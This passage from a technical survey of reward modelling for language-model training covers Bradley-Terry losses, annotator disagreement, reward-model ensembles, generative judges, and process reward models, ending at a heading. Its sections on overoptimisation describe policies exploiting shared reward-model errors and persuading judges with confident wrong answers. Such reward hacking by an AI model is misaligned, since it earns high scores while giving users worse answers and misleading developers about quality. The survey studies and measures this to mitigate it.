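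Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested a better-supported fix for the missing zero point, in which they first trained a model to predict helpfulness grades and then continued with Bradley-Terry training. This added 1.2 points to the plain version's RewardBench accuracy and 1.0 to the scaled version's. Extrapolating the model's parameters beyond where training had stopped brought the accuracy to 94.1. These gains are only in ranking, though. The finished model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, while the regression models' scores mostly stay on the annotators' 0-to-4 scale. The team recommends regression for filtering data by an absolute threshold, so regression better suits a developer who needs scores with a fixed meaning, even though its accuracy is about a point lower.

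Disagreement between annotators is the most common problem. The Bradley-Terry loss can account for some of it because it predicts probabilities. If seven of ten people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is 0.85, which gives A a 70 percent chance of being preferred. The gap is the same whether the other three made a mistake or wanted something different from an answer, and a policy trained on the scores will serve the majority in both cases.

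Nvidia improved annotator agreement in HelpSteer2 by collecting more labels and discarding the ones that conflicted. Annotators' helpfulness grades initially had an agreement of 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified the guidelines, used up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed most, which raised agreement to 0.706. Dropping the responses that still divided annotators raised it to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. Some of this gain is automatic, since keeping the labels that agree will always raise agreement, and it removes real differences in taste along with the mistakes. To find out whether cleaner labels make a better reward model, researchers have to train one on each version of the data.

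### Strong models from a plain loss

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese company Skywork AI started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks and added comparison pairs labeled in different ways. Adding pairs that annotators had judged from the conversation and the two responses alone raised the average by 0.4 points. Giving annotators written guidance for each pair raised it by 1.1. Letting them also use search engines, run code and consult language models, while still making the final decision themselves, raised it by 3.2. In a separate test, pairs that language models had filtered without human examples added only 0.1.

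Their full recipe uses the reward model's errors to decide what to label next. Annotators verify a small set of pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on other pairs predicts their choices. For each verified pair, the pipeline retrieves eight similar unlabelled pairs if the prediction was wrong. If it was correct, the pipeline retrieves fewer as the model's confidence increases, such as three at a probability of 0.69. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and the cycle repeats eight times. The next stage uses no human annotators. The best reward model so far checks tens of millions of public comparisons, and language models rejudge those where it disagrees with the existing label.

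The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that remained out of 40 million, using only the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In the developers' own evaluations, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2.

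Adding more data without curating it had almost no effect. In an earlier version of the data, 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the set, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Among reward models derived from Google's Gemma 2 27B, every version with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original Skywork model, though Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other model families.

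They also used some of the 14 million discarded pairs. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs whose labels their checks had contradicted, and trained an experimental model on these pairs as well. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels in public preference data were reversed.

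## Does combining several reward models help?

Every reward model makes mistakes, and a policy optimised against one tends to exploit them. Combining several might help if their mistakes differ. The setup for testing this comes from Gao and colleagues.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as its gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

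They plotted these scores against the distance d between the optimised policy and the starting one. This is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. If the starting policy's average score is zero, these formulas fit the gold score:

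- Best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The score is back to zero at d = 5, and further optimisation makes the policy worse than it was at the start. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

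β shrinks roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changes with proxy size, so a larger proxy gives a higher peak that comes later. Reinforcement learning covers much more KL distance than best-of-N for the same gain, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

More training data helps too, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad and colleagues later proposed a law in which the maximum achievable gain grows with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. The law closely fits their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Under this law, going from 3,000 to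 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. In their theoretical model, this maximum applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, so an ensemble could get closer to it but not exceed it.

### Three ways to combine scores

The first researchers to test ensembles against overoptimisation in language models were Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They noted that a larger proxy requires a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of an existing one. They compared three rules for combining the scores of k reward models:

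- Mean: add the scores and divide by k.
- Worst case: take the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a constant that the developer chooses.

Suppose three reward models score three of the responses to the problem about Beth's cookies. Their scores are similar for A, the correct worked solution, and for D, the bare answer. Their scores differ for B, the wrong answer, because model 1 rewards its confident layout.

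| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct with working | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.0 | **2.67** |
| B, wrong | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | **3.50** | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| D, correct but bare | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.30 | **2.2** | 2.30 |

The mean selects B, because one large error outweighs two low scores. The worst case avoids B but selects D, because D's lowest score is slightly above A's, even though D is of little use to a pupil. The variance penalty selects A, but it would have selected B with a λ of 0.05, so the result depends on the constant as well as the rule.

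Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

cautious reward = −β × log [ average of exp(−r / β) ]

Here r is each model's score, and β, which is different from the β in the overoptimisation curves, measures how much the developer trusts the spread of scores. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β shrinks towards zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For response B, with β = 1, the full formula gives 1.9. The variance penalty gives 0.25, which is lower than any of the three models' scores, because three scores with one outlier don't follow a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, since finer details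 of the distribution are harder to estimate than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent with five models.

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so each reward model may shift its scores by a different amount, which also causes problems for the worst-case rule. If model 3 scored everything 10 points lower, it would always supply the minimum, and the rule would pick B, the response model 3 scores highest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

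### Two experiments with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The disagreement rate among human annotators is often about 25 percent, so in one version they flipped 25 percent of the gold model's labels. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on identical data, which differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the examples.

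For best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones (70 percent in the paper's abstract). The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation on their own, but they stopped it when combined with a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Adding a fifth model to the first four brought little further benefit.

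Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, asked how the models in an ensemble should differ. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built pretrain ensembles, whose five models come from different pretraining runs, and fine-tune ensembles, whose five models share one pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they used human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. A third task used labels for factual consistency.

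The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. On the summarisation task, the largest averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 samples more than half the time. When one reward model chose the best response, models from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than models from other runs did, because they shared some of the same errors.

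The team judged the resulting policies with a larger reward model. With best-of-N on the summarisation task, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary this often:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The evaluation therefore also used a language model that had not seen the data. By its judgments, ensembles also beat single models on both preference tasks, but pretrain ensembles were significantly better than fine-tune ensembles only on summarisation. In reinforcement learning, true quality fell most often with single models and least often with pretrain ensembles. Ensembles helped little with factual consistency.

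The two studies also disagree about the rules for combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as any alternative and that the minimum was generally worse, while Coste and colleagues found that the mean was the only rule that failed under label noise. The difference may come from the kind of error in each dataset. Labels flipped at random have no pattern, so each reward model may fit them differently, producing divergent scores that a cautious rule can detect. People's errors often have a pattern that every reward model can learn.

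### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such patterns. Lists made up about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected assistant responses in the human data, but roughly half of the assistant's responses after reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, though preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leaves fewer chances for error. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble rewarded the same behavior, so combining them did not stop it. The team argues that ensembles express uncertainty well near their training data, but reinforcement learning moves the policy far from that data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong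 direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits the benefit of averaging. If each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is:

σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of its original value, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. Best-of-N then tends to select responses where the remaining error is large and positive. In their analysis, the worst-case loss from this selection grows with the square root of log N.

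They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Suppose all five models give one extra point to any answer written as a list. Their scores would be the same if lists really were one point better. The variance penalty can't help either, because the models agree. Only outside evidence, such as an answer key or human judgements of the policy's responses, can separate the two cases.

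This also fits one of Gao and colleagues' explanations for their curves. If a proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. The gold score did fall, so they attribute most of the decline to the policy producing responses unlike the proxy's training data. Averaging reduces the noise specific to each model, but it can't correct a mistake that all the models make on unfamiliar text.

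### Cheaper ensembles and large-scale training

A five-model ensemble takes five times as much memory and computation to score each response as a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. It fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averages each parameter across the copies. The resulting model needs no more memory or computation than one copy. Its scores usually differ from the average of the copies' scores, because a neural network isn't a linear function of its parameters.

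Averaging the parameters of several reward models takes the least compute of the ways to combine them. On summarisation, a policy trained with an averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, and averaging more models delayed the point at which quality collapsed. But averaging works only if the models share a pretraining run, because otherwise their parameters may be so far apart that the average is a poor model. It therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which made the stronger ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

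Another approach shares most of the network between ensemble members and varies only a small part. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three linear scoring heads. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the three-headed model reached gold scores similar to those of an ensemble of three full models. Averaging the outputs of linear heads is the same as using one head with averaged weights, so the extra heads add information when scoring only if the rule for combining scores uses their disagreement. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters for each copy, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

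A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point to methods that replace the scoring head with a statistical one, which gives a mean and a variance in one pass. The variance penalty then needs no ensemble, but it still works only if the variance is large where the reward model is wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, which found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error in language reward models. Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether newer methods do better.

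It isn't clear whether developers still use ensembles in large-scale training. Ramé and colleagues argued in 2024 that full ensembles needed too many computing resources to be practical as reward models grew larger. Ensembles remain a standard comparison in research. For example, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tests its method against five-model ensembles and a six-model WARM. The largest reward models in Coste's and Eisenstein's ensembles had 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, respectively, so their gains may not carry over to much larger models.

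All of these experiments measure a reward model mainly by the quality of the policy it produces, using a gold reward or another stand-in for human judgement. Test-set accuracy would not have revealed most of what Eisenstein and colleagues found, because their 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The surveys mention ensembles only briefly and don't give the size of these gains, though Liu and colleagues correctly say that combining models reduces overoptimisation without removing it.

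## What changes when the reward model writes a judgement before it scores?

A discriminative reward model gives a response the same score every time, so a developer who wants several different scores has to train several models. A single generative reward model can write several different critiques of the same response because it picks each token partly at random. Writing a critique first also lets the model check a solution before scoring it.

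### From a critique to a number

GenRM, the verifier that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generative Verifiers*, has a simple version that writes no critique. Its score for a solution y to a problem x is the probability of "Yes" after the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?":

score(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y)

The fuller version, GenRM-CoT, first writes a critique c. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.) The score then depends on the critique too. Because any one critique may contain a mistake, the developers sample K of them, 32 by default, and average the results:

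score(x, y) = (1/K) × [P("Yes" | x, y, c₁) + ... + P("Yes" | x, y, c_K)]

Suppose GenRM-CoT writes three critiques of response B to the problem about Beth's cookies, and response B counts one dozen cookies to a batch instead of two. Two critiques catch the error and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10. The third misses it and gives 0.90. The average is 0.35, so B ranks below a correct solution that all three critiques accept, although the third critique alone could have put B near the top. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that counting "Yes" verdicts instead of averaging probabilities also works well.

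Other generative models compare responses. The judge in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reads two responses, writes its reasoning and names the better one. It is sampled 32 times, and the majority choice is used. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so Mahan and colleagues suggest comparing each one with a fixed reference response. If the judge prefers the new response with probability p, the reward is log[p/(1 − p)], which is the difference between the two responses' scores under the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.39.

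*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that reads any number of responses and writes a score from 1 to 10 for each. The developers add up the scores from several samples, shuffling the responses before each sample so that none benefits from its position. With 32 samples, the totals range from 32 to 320, which separates many responses that would tie in a single sample.

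### Training the judge

The simplest generative reward model is a language model with a grading prompt and no extra training. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs. It chose the preferred response 52 percent of the time when it had to answer at once and 68 percent when it could reason and vote. Training helps further. On grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that GenRM-CoT, built on Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, beat the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was only prompted, when both used the same number of votes.

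Training a judge to write critiques requires example critiques, which Zhang and colleagues had Gemini write. A critique can reach the right verdict without sound reasoning, since a guess between yes and no is right half the time. They therefore showed Gemini a reference solution that reached the right answer, which made errors easier to locate, and then discarded the critiques whose verdicts were wrong. They also dropped a solution altogether unless most of its critiques agreed with the answer checker. Response C, which reaches 6 by nonsense, might be dropped because careful critiques would reject it and the checker would pass it.

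Mahan and colleagues instead trained their judge on its own critiques. Training only on critiques that led to the human choice left accuracy on UltraFeedback at 67.4 percent, no better than before. Training on the failed critiques as well, using DPO, raised it to 73.9 percent. In a third version, another model wrote the critiques after seeing which response was preferred. The judge trained on these matched the DPO-trained judge on UltraFeedback but scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench, whose prompts come from other sources.

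This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' success with reference solutions. One possible reason for the difference is that a reference solution shows how to solve the problem, while a bare verdict only gives the writer a conclusion to defend. Mahan and colleagues suggest another, that the judge learned from critiques unlike those it would write itself.

CLoud combines generative and discriminative reward models by writing a critique and then producing the score with a separate scalar head. Zhang and colleagues note that its training critiques come from a much more capable language model and are not filtered for correctness.

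DeepSeek's method, self-principled critique tuning, trains a model to write its own grading principles for each prompt, then a critique based on them, then the scores. In the first stage, DeepSeek samples judgements from a language model and discards the wrong ones, along with the prompts on which every sample was right. The model learns the format from the remaining judgements. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model with +1 if it scores the best response highest and −1 otherwise. DeepSeek also trained a discriminative "meta" reward model to predict which judgements are correct, and kept only the half of the votes it rated highest.

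Two other models also learn first from written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. *Think-RM* (2025) starts with long chains of reasoning and trains a pairwise judge that can also rate how strongly it prefers a response, from −3 to 3. *RM-R1* (2025) trains a model that writes rubrics and gives reasons for its choice, and reports that the model needed both stages of training and a step that sorts prompts by type of task.

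A reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict doesn't depend on whether the critique is true, and some 2026 work tries to supervise the critique too. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a judge that trains without human feedback and earns a higher reward when its critique resembles the others it sampled for the same responses. This self-training improved Qwen3-14B by 1.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 1.6, while adding a reward for the critiques least like the rest lowered performance. But if most of the samples contain the same mistake, rewarding agreement will reinforce it.

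*EnGRICH* (2026) trains on critiques written by people and uses human feedback as an outside standard for scoring generated critiques. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist, extracts the claims from the generated critique and matches them to the checklist. If the checklist has *h* items, the critique has *a* claims and the total match is *M*, the score is 2*M*/(*a* + *h*). A critique with six claims that matches three of four human points scores 0.6.

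### Scoring by written rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a separate verdict on each of several criteria. Usually, each criterion has a weight, a language model decides whether the response meets it, and the score is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

The cookie rubric gives one point each for finding 96 cookies, dividing by 16 and explaining clearly. Response A earns all three points. Response B gets the wrong answer but divides by 16 and explains itself, so it earns two. Response D gives only the correct answer and earns none. Each criterion is judged correctly, yet the rubric ranks a wrong answer above a correct one because it gives no point for the answer 6. Training on this rubric would do little to teach a policy to get the final answer right.

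The DeepSeek team measured how much the quality of the criteria, or principles, matters on a difficult set of chat comparisons from RewardBench. With no principles, Gemma 2 27B picked the better response 59.1 percent of the time. Principles that it wrote itself raised this to 64.0 percent, and a filtered set from GPT-4o raised it to 68.0. GPT-4o did not improve with its own unfiltered principles (75.9 percent, against 76.1 without any), but it gained 1.7 points with the filtered ones. However, the team filtered by keeping the principles that had led to the right answer, so the experiment shows that better principles exist, but not that a model can recognise them when it doesn't know the answer. In the trained DeepSeek model, principles added 2.4 points on average over four sets of benchmark results.

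### How large is the gain over a discriminative model?

The survey by Liu and colleagues concludes that generative reward models generally outperform discriminative ones. Its main evidence is a table of results from two papers, each of which built both kinds on the same base model. One paper covers models that score steps, and Liu and colleagues read all its numbers off plots. The other, by Zhang and colleagues, reports the share of problems solved with best-of-N, which measures policy quality after selection.

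| Test | Discriminative (percent) | GenRM-CoT (percent) | Origin of the discriminative figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, best-of-32 | 37.0 | 45.3 | Survey's reading of a plot |
| GSM8K, best-of-16 | 91.0 | 93.4 | Survey's reading of a plot |
| MATH500, best-of-32 | 39.0 | 44.6 | Survey's reading of a plot |
| College mathematics, best-of-32 | 53.0 | 56.1 | Printed in the paper |

The GenRM-CoT figures match Zhang and colleagues' figures. On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, the gap is about 28 problems, though this may be off by a few because it was read from a plot. The survey's labels are less accurate than its numbers. It labels the last row MMLU, a test with many subjects, but the row covers only college mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also report gains on three other mathematics subjects, from 0.5 points in elementary mathematics to 3.5 in abstract algebra.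 The survey also groups the word puzzles with tests that resemble the training data, but the verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six, so the puzzles also tested generalisation.

GenRM-CoT and the discriminative model shared a base model, but GenRM-CoT used more computation because it wrote 32 critiques of every solution, while the discriminative model read each one once. Without critiques, GenRM did about as well as the discriminative model or slightly better, so most of GenRM-CoT's gain comes from writing critiques and voting, and little comes from taking the score from the word "Yes".

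The DeepSeek team made a broader comparison, training several kinds of reward model on Gemma 2 27B with all the compatible data. The results below are accuracy on fixed test sets, and the team didn't train a policy with any of the models. "Checkable tasks" is the part of the PPE benchmark with verifiable answers, and the average covers RewardBench, both parts of PPE, and RMB.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Checkable tasks | Average of four |
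|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| CLoud (critique plus scalar head) | 82.0 | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek generative, one judgement | 86.0 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek generative, 32 votes | 88.5 | 60.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek generative, 32 votes with filtering | 90.4 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

With a single judgement, the generative model averages only 1.3 points more than the Bradley-Terry model. On checkable tasks, the Bradley-Terry model scores well above the generative model, even when the generative model uses 32 filtered votes. This fits poorly with the survey's explanation that generative models do better because they make better use of written reasoning, since reasoning ought to help most on checkable tasks. The best result in the table also depends on a discriminative model to pick out the good critiques.

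The reported gain from voting depends on the baseline. Eight votes raised the DeepSeek model's average by 2.7 points over one randomly sampled judgement, but by only 0.7 over one judgement written with the most probable token at each step, which takes no more computation than a random one. Going from eight votes to 32 added 0.4 points.

The evidence for generative models is stronger on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraFeedback, the best judge in the experiments by Mahan and colleagues matched the Bradley-Terry model on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench it scored 81.9 percent, against 78.9 for the best model that wrote no reasoning. When they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, the judge did worse on familiar data, at 90.2 percent against about 94 for the models that wrote no reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning problems it scored 87.2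 percent, against 70.8 for the best of those models, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. On the rest of RewardBench the trained judge scored 75.0 percent, three points below the same language model with no training as a judge. Some of the judge's robustness therefore comes from the underlying language model, and training can reduce it.

### The price of a critique

In the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, each critique could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so generating 32 critiques of one response could take about 65,000 tokens, compared with the equivalent of roughly one token for a discriminative score.

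They asked whether the same computation would do more good if the policy spent it on extra solutions. The alternative they tested is self-consistency, which samples many solutions, takes a majority vote over the final answers and needs no reward model. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques per solution and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution, the cost in units of one solution is:

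cost = S × (1 + λ × V)

The trained verifier wrote critiques up to twice as long as the solutions, so λ, the ratio of critique length to solution length, was 2. Generating four solutions with 32 critiques each therefore took as much compute as generating 260 solutions with none. For the same number of solutions, generative verification did better than voting, as earlier papers had reported. For the same amount of compute, voting did better until the compute budget became large.

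| Model and test | Cost of matching the vote | Gain over the best vote, and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8 times | 3.8 percent at 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained verifier, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double at 256 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64 times | 5.4 percent at 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted verifier, MATH | 4 times | 1.7 percent at 64 times |
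| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5 percent at 16 times |

The paper's abstract gives eight times the compute as the upper limit for matching the vote, but the second and third rows exceed it. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Eight times that puts the point where critiques overtake voting at roughly the compute needed for 1,000 solutions per problem. Beyond that point extra votes add nothing, while critiques can find a correct answer that few of the solutions reached. Critiques helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30 percent on the hardest level of MATH. The tests were small, however. The MATH test used 128 sampled problems, so the 70-billion-parameter model's 1.7 percent gain is about two problems.

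A developer whose budget is past the reversal still has to divide it between solutions and critiques. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution with the budget to the power 0.39. With sixteen times the budget, the best split therefore has about five times as many solutions and three times as many critiques of each.

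The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that sampling more solutions can be more efficient but leaves out the reversal. It also cites Singhi and colleagues when it calls generative models slower than discriminative ones, which is true, but Singhi and colleagues compared generative models with voting. Zhang and colleagues' results on MATH500 allow a rough comparison with discriminative models. GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative model's best-of-32 with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or five instead of 32. If each of the five has 32 critiques that are twice as long as the solution, they take as much compute as generating 325 solutions, about ten times as much as the discriminative route.

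Voting over answers works only when answers can match. A hundred essays on the same subject will have no majority, so for open-ended writing the alternative to a generative judge is a discriminative one. A judge that writes also needs more training. Without general instruction data in the first stage, the DeepSeek model's average at that stage fell from 68.8 to 63.3, below the Bradley-Terry model's.

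### Does the critique explain the score?

Liu and colleagues' survey rates generative reward models as highly interpretable because they give reasons in words. Those reasons explain a score only if they determine it. There is good evidence that writing matters on average, since accuracy rises when the model reasons first and falls when the DeepSeek model skips writing its principles, but this doesn't show that a particular critique explains a particular score.

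In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GenRM-CoT correctly rejects a solution but writes a partly wrong critique. Carol spends four hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly calculates a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gives 12 percent instead of 20. The critique identifies the mix-up of minutes and hours. But it also marks the total as incorrect, even though its own recalculation gives 7.5 hours, so a pupil who relied on it would change a correct step.

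CLoud gives a reason to doubt that the written critique affects the score. When the DeepSeek team sampled eight CLoud critiques per response and averaged the scores, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, because the scores barely varied even though the critiques changed a lot. The scalar head may be scoring the response more or less directly, with little influence from the critique. Or the critiques may have differed in wording but agreed in substance, in which case the scores should be stable. Editing a critique to reverse its main finding and checking whether the score changes to match would distinguish the two explanations.

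The judgement and the score are more closely linked in models that read the score from their own text, but training can weaken that link. When the DeepSeek team put the right answer in the prompt to collect more training examples, the model took shortcuts in some of its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. *RM-R1* reports that its model faithfully follows its own criteria, but bases this on a reading of the model's outputs. The *EnGRICH* measure tests a critique's quality by checking whether it gives the reasons people gave, but a model could pass this test while basing its score on something else.

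### Can a policy persuade the judge?

A reward model that reasons before it scores may catch a wrong answer that is presented confidently. Zhang and colleagues show their discriminative model missing this kind of error. In one example, it scored a solution that had overlooked the word "each" at 0.999, while GenRM-CoT scored it at 0.0015. However, a reward model that is open to argument could also give higher scores to a policy that learns to argue well.

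The survey by Liu and colleagues collects some evidence of this from other settings. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make a policy more persuasive, so that people accept its wrong answers more often. Pan and colleagues studied a loop in which one language model repeatedly revised its text to get better grades from another. The grades kept rising while the real quality fell, even though neither model's parameters changed. The second result is closer to the case of a generative reward model because the judge was a language model.

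Untrained judges also have biases that a policy could exploit. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, the user asked for two ocean animals, and one response named two while the other named three. The untrained judge chose the longer list, citing its detail, while the trained judge's critique pointed out that the user had asked for two. Voting is a weak defence against such a bias because all 32 critiques come from the same model and are likely to share it, just as ensemble members share errors that averaging can't remove.

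Mahan and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work, and the DeepSeek team leave the use of their judge in reinforcement learning to future work, so neither experiment shows how reliable the judge remains when a policy trains against it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a generative verifier in reinforcement learning across several domains. It gives the verifier a reference answer to compare with the policy's answer and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward, without training the verifier on written reasons. A persuasive wrong answer is less likely to earn a high reward when the verifier has the correct one, but this safeguard is available only for questions that already have a reference answer.

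## How is a reward model trained to score each reasoning step?

A process reward model (PRM) gives every step of a response its own score. Researchers began building PRMs partly because a right answer can come from wrong reasoning, as in response C to the problem about Beth's cookies, which adds the four batches to the two dozen and gets 6. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) report in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that when the best earlier system answered a grade-school problem correctly, its working contained a mistake 14 percent of the time. A developer can use an answer key to discard wrong answers but can't use it to find bad working behind a right one, which matters if a pupil is going to learn from the working.

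A single label also carries little information about a long solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks an attempt as wrong. The model must infer where the error is. Labeling each step identifies the first mistake and the correct steps before it.

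### A loss for every step

The usual PRM loss applies the cross-entropy loss for right-or-wrong labels to each step and adds up the results:

loss = −Σ [yᵢ × log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × log(1 − pᵢ)], summed over the steps i

Here yᵢ is the label of step i, either 1 or 0, and pᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Suppose a solution has three steps, the third is wrong, and the model's estimates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.51, so training mostly corrects the estimate for the third step. An outcome reward model would learn only that the solution failed.

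Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to output a one-word verdict after the last token of each step, so one pass through the solution scores every step. Other developers attach a scalar head, and some use a different loss. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes squared error for fractional labels and a pairwise loss that applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two candidate steps. Since the model reads from left to right, its score for step two can't depend on step three. BiPRM, a design mentioned in the survey, adds a right-to-left reading so that later steps can inform earlier scores.

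### Labels from people

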